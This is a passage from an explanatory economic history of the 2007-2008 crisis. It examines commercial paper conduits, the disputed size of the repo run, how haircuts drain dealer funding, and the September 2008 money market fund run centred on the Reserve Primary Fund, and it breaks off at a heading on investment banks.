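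The American rule cannot explain the whole market, because sponsors based outside the United States accounted for about 60% of the paper at the start of 2007. Most European regulators also allowed low or zero capital charges, so capital rules may still explain much of that paper, but the 2004 decision does not. Covitz and colleagues found that programmes sponsored by mortgage lenders, finance companies and other non-bank firms more than doubled between 2004 and 2007, to $400 billion. Those sponsors did not face bank capital requirements, although some paid banks for guarantees. Acharya and colleagues called the avoidance of capital rules "the main motive" for conduits in an earlier draft, but "an important motive" in the published article, which is easier to defend.

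Capital rules also do not explain why anyone bought the paper. Buyers lent more than $1 trillion for a few weeks at a time at almost the lowest rate in the market. The obvious candidates are the cash pools that Pozsar describes, which could not insure their deposits or get enough Treasury bills. This demand favoured short-term debt that seemed safe, but it did not require a conduit. Banks could have sold commercial paper in their own names and kept the assets on their balance sheets, though they would have had to hold capital against those assets. It seems most likely that demand for safe places to put cash determined the scale of this borrowing, while capital rules determined how much of it went through conduits.

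Higher capital charges might therefore have prevented most of the bank-sponsored conduits without removing the cash that funded them. In a New York Fed press release about their study, Pozsar and co-authors warned that stricter standards for banks would likely make shadow banking more profitable, partly because reforms had done little to stop large cash pools from forming outside the banking system.

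## Repo lending and the dispute over how large the run was

Repo lenders relied mainly on collateral, whereas investors in asset-backed commercial paper relied mainly on a bank's promise to repay them. During 2007 and 2008, some repo lenders demanded more collateral and others stopped lending. Gorton and Metrick (2009), in *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo*, argued that this was the central panic of the crisis, a bank run in which the depositors were large institutions. Economists who later obtained figures on the amounts lent found a much smaller run in the part of the market their figures covered. Economists still disagree about the rest because nobody kept full records of it.

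### One repo trade

In Gorton and Metrick's example, a dealer owns a bond with a market value of $100. It sells the bond to a lender for $80 and agrees to buy it back later for $88. In effect, the dealer has borrowed $80 and will pay $8 in interest, so the repo rate is 10% ($8 divided by $80). The loan is $20 less than the bond's value, so the haircut is 20%. Real repo rates were far lower, and most of the loans lasted one night or a few days.

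If the dealer pays, the lender receives $88 and returns the bond. If the dealer fails, the lender can sell the bond and recover the full $88 unless the bond's price has fallen by more than 12%. Collateral therefore gave a large lender some of the safety that deposit insurance gave a household. In a crisis, however, an insurer still pays a fixed sum whatever has happened to the bank's assets, while collateral is worth only what a buyer will pay for it that day.

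Collateral also helps only if the lender can get at it. When an American company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay normally stops creditors from seizing its property while a court sorts out their claims. A repo lender that had to wait months would bear any fall in the bond's price, and a money market fund might not have the cash to pay its own investors. During the 1980s repo gained an exemption from the stay, so a lender could sell the collateral at once. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014), in *Sizing Up Repo*, call this a central reason for the market's growth. American Home Mortgage, the lender whose bankruptcy preceded the commercial paper run, sued the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and the court upheld the exemption.

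The exemption was a legal privilege, much like those that came with a bank charter, but the borrower did not have to be a supervised bank. It also allowed many lenders to try to sell the same kinds of bonds on the same day after a large dealer failed.

### How a higher haircut takes funding away

Suppose a dealer finances $100 billion of bonds in the repo market at a 5% haircut, borrowing $95 billion and putting in $5 billion of its own. If lenders raise the haircut to 25%, they will lend only $75 billion against the same bonds. The dealer loses $20 billion of funding, just as a bank would if depositors withdrew that amount, even though every lender is still willing to lend.

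A dealer that sells bonds to replace the money gains only $25 towards the shortfall for each $100 of bonds sold, because it loses the $75 it could have borrowed against them. To cover $20 billion, it would have to sell $80 billion of bonds. A dealer can hold bonds worth at most its own money divided by the haircut, so $5 billion supports $100 billion of bonds at a 5% haircut but only $20 billion at 25%.

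Sales on that scale push prices down. If the bonds lose 2% of their value before the dealer can sell them, the dealer loses $2 billion of its $5 billion in capital, and the remaining $3 billion supports only $12 billion of bonds. A fall of 5% would wipe out all of it. Other dealers hold similar bonds, so their collateral is worth less too, and lenders who doubt those dealers raise haircuts again. That leads to more sales and still lower prices.

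Gorton and Metrick illustrate the effect on the whole system with a repo market of $10 trillion. With no haircuts, the market provides $10 trillion of financing, but an average haircut of 20% leaves borrowers $2 trillion short. Banks raised some money early in the crisis by issuing new securities, but far less than $2 trillion.

### What Gorton and Metrick measured

Gorton and Metrick wanted to explain why bonds that had nothing to do with housing also lost value. Their evidence came from two sets of dealers' data. The larger contained 392 series of credit spreads, which measure the extra interest investors require for holding a risky asset. Most of the series covered securitised bonds and related assets, including bonds backed by car loans, credit-card debts and student loans.

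They compared the spreads with an index of risky subprime mortgage securities and with the premium banks paid to borrow from one another for three months without collateral. This interbank premium was about 8 basis points in the first half of 2007, but reached 96 that September and 364 in October 2008. Changes in the subprime index predicted changes in the other spreads no better than random noise. Changes in the interbank premium were much better predictors, with a statistically significant positive link to spreads in 66% of the American asset classes without subprime exposure.

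Gorton and Metrick concluded that lenders had begun to fear that dealers would fail and leave them with hard-to-sell bonds. Consistent with this, repo rates rose with the interbank premium for all five kinds of collateral that could be tested. Haircuts rose instead with the expected volatility of the collateral, but only for three of the five. These are correlations, and Gorton and Metrick accept that they cannot separate the causes, because banks looked riskier and collateral looked less certain at the same time.

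The second data set produced their best-known result, an index of average haircuts that rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. The figures came from one high-quality dealer's trades with other high-quality dealers. The index weighted nine classes of collateral equally, none of them Treasury securities, and set a class's haircut at 100% once nobody would lend against it. Three classes of subprime and other complex securities reached 100%, which alone would add 33 points to the index. That implies an average haircut of roughly 25% for the other six at the peak.

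A rise from zero to 25% is still severe for a dealer with little capital. But Gorton and Metrick had no figures for how much borrowing each class supported, so their index weighted every class equally. The index is good evidence that dealers imposed much harsher terms on one another, but it doesn't reliably measure how much money left the market.

This also weakens the $2 trillion example, which applies one haircut to the entire market. Treasuries backed about half of large dealers' repo borrowing in the summer of 2008, according to figures in *Repo Over the Financial Crisis* (Copeland and Martin, 2021). ICMA, a trade association for the bond and repo markets, likewise argues that Gorton and Metrick calibrated their model badly. ICMA's members had a stake in the question, because Gorton and Metrick's paper encouraged proposals for compulsory minimum haircuts.

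### Bilateral and tri-party repo

The later studies reached different answers partly because they looked at different markets. In bilateral repo, the borrower and lender exchange cash and securities directly. Dealers use it to trade with one another and with clients such as hedge funds, and either side can ask for a particular security. In tri-party repo, a clearing bank stands between the borrower and lender, holds and values the collateral, and checks that the haircut is right. In 2008 the clearing banks in the United States were JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon.

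Tri-party repo suited lenders that had plenty of cash but did not want to manage collateral, such as money market funds and securities lenders. Securities lenders lend shares and bonds, mostly to investors betting on a fall in price, and invest the cash they receive as security.

Cash often passed from one market to the other. Suppose a money market fund lends $1 to dealer B, which lends it to dealer A, which lends it to a hedge fund. The same Treasury bond can serve as collateral at every step, because each dealer passes on the bond it receives. The repo loans now total $3, although only $1 has come in from outside. The Federal Reserve's statistics on its primary dealers, the firms it trades with directly, would count $2.

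Estimates of the market's size therefore vary widely. Gorton and Metrick thought American repo was probably at least as large as the whole banking system, which had $10 trillion of assets. *Repo Runs* (Copeland, Martin and Walker, 2011) puts dealers' repo borrowing at about $6.1 trillion in July and August 2008, though that figure too counts some money more than once. About 40% of it was tri-party.

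### The fall in lending by money funds and securities lenders

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to measure how much cash had entered the shadow banking system from outside. They collected about 16,000 repo loans from the quarterly filings of the 20 largest money market fund families and added survey data from securities lenders. Together these two groups provided more than half of the outside repo lending to dealers.

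Before the crisis, only $196 billion of this lending was secured by private asset-backed securities (securitised debt without government backing). That was about 4% of all such securities outstanding. Most of the collateral was Treasuries or the debt and mortgage securities of government-backed agencies. Commercial paper financed far more private securities than repo did, and shrank by far more.

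| Short-term funding of private asset-backed securities ($ billion) | Mid-2007 | Early 2009 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-backed commercial paper | 1,173 | 511 | 662 |
| Securities that money funds and securities lenders held directly | 745 | 175 | 570 |
| Repo from money funds and securities lenders | 196 | 14 | 182 |

The 2009 figure for commercial paper excludes paper that the Federal Reserve was funding. Repo accounted for about 13% of the total fall. Commercial paper began to shrink in the summer of 2007, while repo against private securities kept growing until early 2008, around the time the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. A run on this part of the repo market therefore cannot have started the crisis.

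These lenders did not raise haircuts much either. Their haircuts on corporate bonds and private asset-backed securities rose from about 3–4% to 5–7%. But the quantity of repo backed by private asset-backed securities fell by 93%, so the lenders were mostly refusing this collateral rather than asking for more of it. Dealers still owned such securities and needed to finance them, which suggests that the fall came from lenders withdrawing rather than from dealers no longer seeking loans.

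Some dealers lost much more repo funding than others. Just before Bear Stearns collapsed, private securities, including corporate debt, backed almost half of the repo that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup obtained from money market funds. The share was over 80% at Wachovia, a commercial bank, and close to zero at Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland. The dealers with the highest shares later tended to lose the most repo funding, and investors thought they were the most likely to default.

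Krishnamurthy and colleagues are cautious about causation. A dealer may have relied on private collateral because the dealer was already weak, in which case its loss of repo was partly a symptom of that weakness. Funds that refused private collateral usually kept lending to the same dealers against Treasuries. On 30 September 2008, two weeks after Lehman failed, haircuts differed by type of collateral but hardly at all between safe and risky borrowers. The Federal Reserve was lending to dealers by then, which may have made other lenders less worried about the weaker ones.

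### Lehman's last week

Copeland and colleagues measured margins in tri-party repo using daily records from July 2008 to January 2010. A margin is the extra collateral as a percentage of the loan. (A 7% margin equals a haircut of about 6.5%.) Margins on Treasuries and agency debt did not change during the crisis, while the typical margin on collateral without government backing rose from 5% to 7%. Margins rose far more in bilateral loans from dealers to clients such as hedge funds. For subprime collateral, the gap between bilateral and tri-party margins peaked at more than 40 percentage points.

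Tri-party margins would have given a dealer little warning of trouble. Lehman's were almost identical to those of other large dealers until the week before it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008.

| 2008 | Lehman's tri-party lenders | Its margin compared with other large dealers (percentage points) | Share of its collateral without government backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July average | 70 | −0.05 | 25% |
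| 8 September | 69 | +0.03 | 31% |
| 9 September | 63 | −0.03 | 32% |
| 10 September | 50 | +0.48 | 31% |
| 11 September | 48 | +0.66 | 32% |
| 12 September | 41 | +1.11 | 39% |
| 15 September | 16 | +4.11 | 70% |

The collateral Lehman financed in this market shrank by 12% between 9 and 10 September and by another 26% between 11 and 12 September. Its margin rose only slightly, and mostly because its mix of collateral worsened. Lenders also withdrew loans backed by Treasuries, so by the end many of them seem to have been avoiding Lehman itself, not just its riskier bonds.

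Only part of this was a run by lenders. The court-appointed bankruptcy examiner cited sources who described much of the reduction as Lehman's own choice. Hedge funds were also moving their business elsewhere and taking securities that Lehman had been using as collateral. But the examiner reported that Fidelity, a large fund manager, had asked on 12 September for its overnight loans back.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite other economists' explanation for why lenders left instead of asking for more collateral. Dealers and their tri-party lenders fixed haircuts in agreements with the clearing bank and rarely revised them, so refusing to lend was easier. In bilateral repo, the two sides could set a new haircut for each trade. The bilateral arrangement is usually better for a borrower, since losing a quarter of its funding is less dangerous than losing all of it overnight.

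The clearing banks' daily routine made it easy for repo lenders to stop lending. Each morning the banks returned the lenders' cash and the dealers' securities, then lent the dealers money to get through the day. New loans replaced the old ones in the evening. Even a lender that had agreed to a longer loan might therefore refuse to provide its cash again if the dealer defaulted during the day.

Lehman was an exception. Among 14 other dealers, Copeland and colleagues found that a dealer's default risk, measured by the price of insurance against default, had almost no connection to its margins or to how much it could borrow. Lenders may have felt safe because they held collateral. But Lehman's funding also looked stable until days before it failed, so stable funding was weak evidence that a dealer was safe.

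### The lenders missing from the data

Gorton and Metrick returned to the question with Chase Ross in *Who Ran on Repo?* (2020), which argued that the other researchers had looked for the run among the wrong lenders. The data are good for tri-party repo, which money market funds and other regulated lenders dominate, but poor for bilateral repo, which hedge funds, offshore institutions and other lightly regulated pools of cash tend to use.

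They used the Federal Reserve's national accounts, which record what borrowers say they owe and what lenders say they have lent. Most borrowers were banks and dealers, which report their debts, but many lenders reported nothing, so recorded borrowing was larger than recorded lending. In mid-2007 the gap, listed in the accounts as a statistical discrepancy, was larger than the lending of any identified group.

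| Source of net repo funding ($ billion) | Mid-2007 | Early 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical discrepancy | 632 | 63 |
| Foreign lenders | 519 | 53 |
| Money market funds | 435 | 578 |
| All others | 340 | 355 |
| Total | 1,926 | 1,049 |

Net repo funding to banks and dealers alone fell by $914 billion, about half its level before the crisis. But money market funds lent more, partly because investors leaving other short-term debt moved into the funds. A study of these funds would therefore miss most of the fall in lending.

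A 2004 survey of 15 large dealers helps show who the missing lenders might have been. It put bilateral repo at $3.9 trillion and tri-party repo at $1.4 trillion. Money market funds accounted for no more than about 2% of the bilateral total, and hedge funds and other investment managers for 17%. Even if the survey counted every bilateral loan twice and no tri-party loan twice, bilateral repo would still have been nearly 50% larger than tri-party repo.

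This is a good reason not to treat $182 billion as the size of the whole run. The evidence that hedge funds ran is much weaker. The discrepancy also includes errors from every other line of the accounts, and it does not identify any lender. The survey took place three years before the crisis and did not separate lending from borrowing, although hedge funds often borrow from dealers. The $914 billion figure covers loans against every kind of collateral, including Treasuries, and for banks it also includes federal funds, which are unsecured loans between banks.

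Gorton and colleagues also argue that official figures miss a large amount of borrowing because accounting rules let a dealer offset some repo loans it has made against repo loans it owes. Six large firms reported at most $1.1 trillion of repo debt on their balance sheets but had pledged up to $4.5 trillion of securities. By early 2009 their pledged securities had fallen by $2.7 trillion. The pledged total counts securities that passed along a chain and includes collateral for other kinds of trades, so the fall does not measure how much cash left the system. But if the lender at one end of a chain raises its haircut, the dealer in the middle has to find extra collateral, even if its own borrowing and lending cancel out on paper.

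Gorton, Laarits and Metrick (2018), in *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response*, looked for evidence of the run in the collateral that borrowers brought to the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes. They found that the haircut on a type of collateral was related to how likely borrowers were to bring it there. This result helps address the main weakness of the original haircut index because it connects haircuts to actual borrowing. It is also consistent with the finding of Krishnamurthy and colleagues that dealers with more private collateral borrowed more from the Federal Reserve.

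But a dealer might also have gone to the Federal Reserve because it was cheaper. On 1 October 2008, one programme charged 1.51% to swap private securities for Treasuries. In the private market, borrowing against private collateral cost about 7 percentage points more than borrowing against Treasuries. Use of these programmes is therefore not an exact measure of how much private funding had disappeared.

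### The fall in Treasury repo

Copeland and Martin later combined several sources to divide the market by collateral and type of trade. They compared the ten weeks before Lehman's failure with mid-October to mid-December 2008. The table groups their figures for large dealers' repo borrowing. The tri-party rows include a service that dealers use to borrow from one another on the same platform.

| Collateral and market ($ billion) | Before | After | Change |
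|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries, tri-party | 553 | 645 | +17% |
| Treasuries, bilateral | 1,847 | 1,285 | −30% |
| Other collateral, tri-party | 1,877 | 1,600 | −15% |
| Other collateral, bilateral | 712 | 557 | −22% |

More than half of the total fall was in repo backed by Treasuries, the collateral that frightened lenders should have wanted most. Lending against Treasuries rose in the tri-party market but fell in bilateral repo. Dealers use bilateral repo both to raise cash and to borrow particular Treasury bonds, perhaps to deliver to a customer. When they do less of this trading with customers, known as market-making, repo shrinks even if no lender has lost confidence in them.

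Copeland and Martin think this explains much of the fall. If clients had been running from risky dealers, bilateral repo should have shrunk most at the dealers whose risk had risen most. They found no significant link between changes in a dealer's bilateral Treasury repo and either the cost of insuring its debt or the interest rate on its commercial paper.

This weakens the case for a general run in the autumn of 2008, but it does not rule out an earlier or narrower one. The data begin in July 2008, a year after the panic started and four months after Bear Stearns collapsed. The tests of dealer risk exclude Lehman, the clearest case of a run. Copeland and Martin had no information on individual clients, so they could not test whether dealers had cut off particular borrowers. The published article, *Repo over the Financial Crisis* (Copeland and Martin, 2025), concludes only that something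 other than clients' fears about dealers caused at least part of the decline.

European figures are of little help in understanding the American run. ICMA cites an estimate that unsecured lending between financial firms in the euro area shrank by €327 billion between 2008 and 2011, while repo grew by €212 billion. Collateral evidently kept some lenders in the market after others had left. But repo could grow in Europe over three years even if a few American dealers suddenly lost their funding.

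### What missing records leave unsettled

The estimates of $182 billion and $914 billion can both be right, because the first covers only loans that two groups of lenders made against private asset-backed securities, while the second covers loans that all lenders made to banks and dealers against any collateral. Nobody disputes that lending against private securities collapsed in the market that money funds used, or that haircuts rose far more in bilateral repo than in tri-party repo.

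Nobody has a record of bilateral repo in 2007 and early 2008 that shows who lent, how much and against what collateral. If offshore and unregulated lenders were financing large amounts of private mortgage securities, the run may have been several times larger than $182 billion. Treasuries backed most bilateral repo in the summer of 2008, which makes the highest guesses less likely. Their share was similar six years later, at 79% in an October 2014 estimate from Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. But the market was so large that even a small share of it could amount to hundreds of billions of dollars.

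The motive for the higher haircuts is also uncertain, because several explanations fit the haircut data. Gorton and Metrick think lenders were protecting themselves from borrowers who might fail. Krishnamurthy and colleagues think the pattern looks more like a credit crunch, in which dealers short of capital and cash tightened terms for everyone they lent to. Copeland and colleagues add that many hedge funds had relied on a single dealer for their borrowing. When Bear Stearns collapsed, these funds rushed to find other dealers, who could demand better terms for themselves.

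For the dealers that failed or nearly failed, the total size of the run matters less than which firms lost funding. Unlike the commercial banks that backed conduits, dealers could not normally borrow from the Federal Reserve. A run that was small relative to the financial system could therefore cause a dealer to fail if it had to renew much of its borrowing every night.

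## Money market funds and the run of September 2008

Money market funds were among the lenders that left asset-backed commercial paper in 2007 and refused private repo collateral in 2008. Their own investors could withdraw their money on any day, and in September 2008 many did. The funds held $3.58 trillion just before that run, according to the Federal Reserve Board study *The Cross Section of Money Market Fund Risks and Financial Crises* (McCabe, 2010). Prime funds, which mainly buy the short-term debt of banks and companies, held $2.18 trillion of this. Government funds, which hold Treasury and agency debt and repo backed by it, had $0.89 trillion. Tax-exempt funds, which lend mostly to states and cities, had the rest.

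### From deposit-rate ceilings to a $3.8 trillion industry

The founders of a company called Reserve opened the first money market fund in 1970. The Regulation Q caps on bank interest did not apply to the fund, so it could pass on whatever the market paid, minus a fee. Few savers could buy commercial paper directly, because borrowers usually sold it in amounts of $100,000 or more.

Money market funds held about $4 billion in the late 1970s, according to Gorton and Metrick's *Regulating the Shadow Banking System* (2010). Interest rates rose sharply from 1977, and the funds grew by more than $2 billion a month in the first five months of 1979. By 1980 they held $76.4 billion.

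In 1982 Congress let banks compete with money market funds by offering similar accounts without an interest-rate ceiling, and these accounts attracted $300 billion within three months. The funds still grew to $1.8 trillion in 2000 and $3.8 trillion in 2008. The ceilings therefore explain how the industry began but not most of its size.

Institutions with large amounts of cash explain more of the later growth. *Money Market Fund Reform* (2009), a proposal from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that household investors' holdings in taxable funds rose from $835 billion to $1.36 trillion over the ten years to the end of 2008, while institutional holdings rose from $516 billion to $2.48 trillion. By January 2008, about 80% of American companies kept at least some of their cash in money market funds.

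### How a fund kept its price at $1

A mutual fund must normally price its shares at the current market value of what it owns, so the price changes from day to day. In 1983 the SEC adopted rule 2a-7, which let money market funds use two other methods.

Under the amortised cost method, a fund values a security at its purchase price and adds the expected gain in equal daily steps. Suppose it pays $990,000 for commercial paper that will repay $1 million in 100 days. It adds $100 a day, so after 50 days it values the paper at $995,000, even if a buyer would pay only $985,000. The other method, penny rounding, lets a fund round its share price to the nearest cent, so a share worth $0.996 still sells for $1.

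The SEC reasoned that safe debt close to maturity will soon be repaid in full, so a temporary fall in its market price hardly matters. The rule therefore limited the risk, maturity and concentration of a fund's holdings. A fund also had to compare its $1 price periodically with the market value of its assets. If the two differed by more than half a cent a share, its board had to consider promptly whether to change the price. Cutting the price below $1 is called "breaking the buck".

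Money market funds were closely regulated, but the rules mostly dealt with what the funds owned. Unlike banks, the funds had no capital to absorb losses and no insurance for their investors. Gorton and Metrick point out that banks pay for deposit insurance, while the funds paid nothing to promise investors $1 a share. That promise was only implied, and every prospectus had to warn investors that they could lose money.

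The fixed price made a share almost as convenient as a bank deposit. Investors could write cheques on their funds without working out a taxable gain or loss each time. Some state and local governments could put cash in money market funds only because the price was fixed. Investors like these had a strong reason to withdraw their money if the price might change.

### The advantage of leaving first

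Suppose a fund loses 1.2% of its assets but still pays $1 a share. Each share is worth $0.988, so everyone who redeems at $1 takes out slightly more than their portion of the assets, and the remaining investors bear the difference. If a fraction f of investors has left, each remaining share is worth (0.988 − f) / (1 − f).

| Investors who redeem at $1 | Value of each remaining share |
|---|---|
| None | $0.988 |
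| 20% | $0.985 |
| 40% | $0.98 |
| 60% | $0.97 |
| 80% | $0.94 |
| 90% | $0.88 |

A loss of 1.2% is well over the half-cent limit, so investors can redeem at $1 only until the board acts. After a smaller loss, a fund can pay $1 for longer. If it loses 0.4%, its shares are worth $0.996 and it can still round up to $1. But once 20% of investors have redeemed at $1, the remaining shares are worth (0.996 − 0.20) / 0.80, or $0.995, and any further redemptions take the fund past the limit.

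In the Diamond–Dybvig model, a bank can suffer a run without having lost anything. Investors in a money market fund gain by leaving early only if the fund has made a loss or may make one. But a fund that has to sell paper quickly when there are few buyers will make a loss, so investors may redeem just because they expect many others to.

Large investors had already responded to small differences between the price of money market fund shares and their value. On 6 November 2002 the Federal Reserve cut its target interest rate by half a percentage point. This raised the value of the funds' older, higher-yielding paper, but their shares still cost $1. McCabe reports that $168 billion flowed into money market funds over the next three weeks, $167 billion of it into institutional funds.

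### How sponsors hid earlier losses

Before September 2008, only one fund had broken the buck since the SEC adopted rule 2a-7. That fund, which was small and held mostly by banks, paid its investors 96 cents a share in 1994. Other funds had lost money, but their sponsors, the firms that managed them, had covered the losses. A sponsor could buy a bad security from its fund for more than the market price, or promise to cover any loss on it. Sponsors did this for three issues of commercial paper in 1989 and 1990. Twenty-five sponsors supported their funds in 1994, after a sudden rise in interest rates reduced the value of the funds' assets.

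Sponsors were not obliged to support their funds, but a fund that broke the buck would have ruined its sponsor's reputation. Sponsors generally avoided promising support in advance, because doing so would probably have forced them to bring the fund onto their own balance sheets. The banks behind commercial paper conduits had at least signed contracts to provide support and held a little capital against those commitments. Investors in a money market fund had to guess whether its sponsor would be willing and able to pay.

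The commercial paper run of 2007 made this informal protection look reliable. More than half of institutional prime funds held paper from programmes that led at least one sponsor to support a fund. Sponsors supported at least 44 funds, and none broke the buck. In the three weeks to 29 August 2007, investors withdrew only $14 billion from prime funds, or 0.8% of their assets. Those assets grew by $425 billion over the following year.

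Some sponsors lost a great deal of money supporting their funds. Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, reported $1.8 billion of such losses in 2007 and 2008. Yet investors could not tell from the $1 share price which funds had been in trouble. McCabe found that funds with higher yields before the 2007 crisis were more likely to need help, so a higher yield was a useful warning, but many investors saw it as a reason to buy.

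### The Reserve Primary Fund

The company that had opened the first money market fund also ran the Reserve Primary Fund. This fund had a reputation for caution, and for a decade it had earned less than its average competitor. In the summer of 2007 it began buying higher-yielding commercial paper, including debt issued by Lehman Brothers. Its yield jumped relative to its competitors' yields, and its assets more than tripled between August 2007 and August 2008.

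Other managers had the same incentive. McCabe estimates that an institutional fund whose yield stayed one standard deviation above average for a year could expect extra inflows equal to 6% of its assets. Kacperczyk and Schnabl (2012), in *How Safe are Money Market Funds?*, also found that inflows responded strongly to returns. Sponsors that sold other financial services took less risk, which suggests they were protecting the rest of their business.

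Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September 2008. The Primary Fund held $785 million of Lehman's debt, about 1.2% of the fund's $62 billion of assets. Investors withdrew roughly $10 billion before State Street, the bank that held the fund's assets, stopped paying. Investors asked to withdraw about $28 billion more. In *Reserve Management Company, Inc., Resrv Partners, Inc., Bruce Bent Sr* (2009), the SEC announced a fraud lawsuit alleging that the management company had falsely told investors it would protect the fund's $1 share price.

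At 4 p.m. on Tuesday the fund announced that its shares were worth $0.97. A total loss on the Lehman debt would have lowered them only to about $0.988. The first-mover advantage can account for the rest. If the fund owed $1 a share on all the redemptions requested, about 63% of its assets, each remaining share was worth (0.988 − 0.63) / 0.37, or roughly $0.97. Falling prices may also have contributed, because the fund had been rushing to sell its other holdings.

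On 22 September the SEC allowed the fund to suspend redemptions, and two years later the fund still had not returned all the money. For a company that had planned to pay its bills from the fund, the delay may have mattered more than a loss of three cents in the dollar.

The five other managers whose funds held Lehman debt all protected their investors, according to Crane Data, which tracks the industry. Reserve had no affiliate with enough money to do the same. Investors now knew that a sponsor might not pay, and they began to leave even funds that held no Lehman debt. Putnam, another manager, halted redemptions from one of its institutional prime funds that week. Sponsors supported almost 20% of all money market funds in September and October.

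The Investment Company Institute's *Money Market Funds* (2012), a trade association's account, stresses that the crisis began in the banks and that only one fund failed to pay $1 a share. Both points are accurate, but the second is little evidence of how safe the funds were on their own, because many needed help from their sponsors.

### How much money left

Published figures for the withdrawals differ widely and cover different funds and dates. The SEC gives about $300 billion. Vergara (2022) gives $439 billion in *United States*, a Yale Program on Financial Stability case study of the government guarantee that followed. Kacperczyk and Schnabl (2010) give $172 billion in *When Safe Proved Risky*.

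| Amount | Funds covered | Period in 2008 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $172 billion | The whole industry | 16 to 19 September | Kacperczyk and Schnabl |
| About $300 billion | Prime funds | Week of 15 September | SEC |
| $439 billion | "MMFs" (money market funds), probably prime funds only | 10 September to 1 October | Vergara |
| $450 billion | Prime funds | Four weeks from 10 September | McCabe |
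| $234 billion | Funds investing mainly in private debt | September to December | Gorton and Metrick |

The $439 billion is probably not a net figure for the whole industry, because government funds took in very large sums during the same weeks and the figure is close to McCabe's for prime funds over a slightly longer period. The $300 billion covers only the first week and, according to *Runs on Money Market Mutual Funds* (Schmidt, Timmermann and Wermers, 2013), includes redemptions that investors requested from Reserve but never received. The total for September to December is smaller because prime funds began to grow again in mid-October.

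Most of the money stayed in the industry. Investors moved it from funds that lent to banks and companies into funds that lent to the government.

### Which funds were vulnerable

McCabe compared withdrawals from 116 institutional and 135 retail prime funds between 9 September and 7 October. Across the industry, institutional prime funds lost $410 billion, or 30% of their assets, while retail prime funds lost $40 billion, or 5%. Among the institutional funds he studied, ten lost more than half of their assets and another twelve lost 40% to 50%, but twenty took in more money than they paid out.

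He tested whether three kinds of risk, mostly measured before the run, could explain these differences. The first was that a fund owned risky assets, which he measured by its yield before fees over the previous year. The second was that its investors were likely to leave suddenly, which he judged by its fees, how much its weekly flows had varied and how strongly those flows had followed its yield. The third was that its sponsor was too weak to help, which he measured by whether the sponsor belonged to a banking group and the cost of insuring its debt against default.

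Among institutional funds, a yield one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra outflow of 9 percentage points, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of insuring the sponsor's debt was associated with an extra 12 points. Funds with low fees, which tend to attract large and well-informed investors, also had larger outflows. Top credit ratings made no significant difference. Twelve large funds accounted for more than half of the outflow from institutional funds.

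Holding Lehman debt predicted larger withdrawals only in the week to 16 September. The following week it predicted smaller ones, perhaps because sponsors had by then announced they would cover the losses. Retail investors mostly left later and in smaller numbers, and did not respond significantly to a fund's yield or its sponsor's strength.

These results are correlations, and a high yield could reflect a skilful manager instead of a risky portfolio. McCabe therefore repeated the test using only the part of each fund's yield that the mix and maturity of its assets could explain, and the result held. The finding about sponsors is less secure, because he had default insurance prices for the sponsors of only 43% of the funds.

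### Which investors ran

Schmidt and colleagues used daily data to examine whether investors withdrew because they expected others to withdraw or because they had identified weak funds.

Schmidt and colleagues also used quantile regression, which estimates how a fund's characteristics affect the worst outflows as well as typical ones, because an average can hide heavy withdrawals from a few funds. Suppose investors withdraw 5% of the money in ten similar funds in a day. If each fund loses 5%, all of them can probably pay from cash and securities that are easy to sell. If eight lose nothing and two lose 25%, those two may have to sell other assets at very low prices.

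A small minority of funds suffered most of the withdrawals between 17 and 19 September. Institutions withdrew fastest, especially from large funds with low fees, high yields and a history of volatile flows. They also tended to leave funds whose managers had a large share of institutional money across their money market funds, since such a manager might have to support several funds at once. Retail investors followed some of the same patterns, but more slowly.

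Schmidt and colleagues conclude that both motives were at work. The two are hard to separate because one of the most useful things to know about a fund was who else had invested in it. A treasurer who left a fund full of other treasurers was choosing carefully, but was also leaving because they expected the others to leave.

Some evidence points more directly to fear spreading between funds. *Contagious Runs in Money Market Funds* found that when one fund joined the government guarantee, daily flows to a fund that had not joined improved by $1.8 million. The first fund's joining did not make the second fund's assets or sponsor any safer, so the second fund's investors were probably reacting to the lower risk of a run elsewhere.

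Investors who stayed could also be left with a worse portfolio. Strahan and a co-author found that, immediately after the run, the funds with the heaviest withdrawals held riskier and longer-term assets than other funds. This would happen if the funds had used their safest and shortest-term holdings to meet redemptions.

### How the run reached borrowers

Money market funds owned almost 40% of all commercial paper. Managers who expected large redemptions the next day wanted cash, so when paper matured they often kept the money instead of lending it again. In the last two weeks of September, the funds cut their holdings of top-rated commercial paper by $200.3 billion, or 29%.

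Other investors did not replace the money that the funds withdrew. The Cato Institute (2022) reports that the whole commercial paper market shrank by $207 billion in the second half of September, almost exactly the amount by which the funds had cut their holdings. Cato disputes that the market froze, because the fall was only 11% and $1.6 trillion of paper was still outstanding on 1 October.

The amount of commercial paper outstanding understates the trouble borrowers were in, although the objection to the word "frozen" is fair. Three-month paper that a company had sold in August still counted in the total on 1 October, even if nobody would have bought new paper from that company. The SEC reports that some borrowers could sell only overnight paper. Those who could still borrow for three months paid 2 to 3.5 percentage points more than the Treasury did, compared with 0.25 to 1 point more before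 the run.

Banks and other financial firms were the main borrowers in this market, and they lost the most funding. Their unsecured commercial paper fell from $806 billion on 10 September to $568 billion on 22 October. Industrial companies that had trouble selling paper drew on backup credit lines from banks that were also short of cash.

Withdrawals from the funds slowed after 19 September, when the Treasury announced a guarantee for their investors. The guarantee did not make fund managers more willing to lend to banks and companies, and they kept moving money into government debt. Within a month of Reserve's announcement, total commercial paper outstanding had fallen from $1.76 trillion to $1.43 trillion.

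## How investment banks were supervised and how their funding failed

Five large American investment banks (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns) depended on money market funds and other short-term lenders to renew their loans, often every night. Unlike the conduits and money market funds, these banks had a supervisor that checked their capital and cash. Bear Stearns was meeting that supervisor's requirements for both when it ran out of money in March 2008.

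### What the firms did and who funded them

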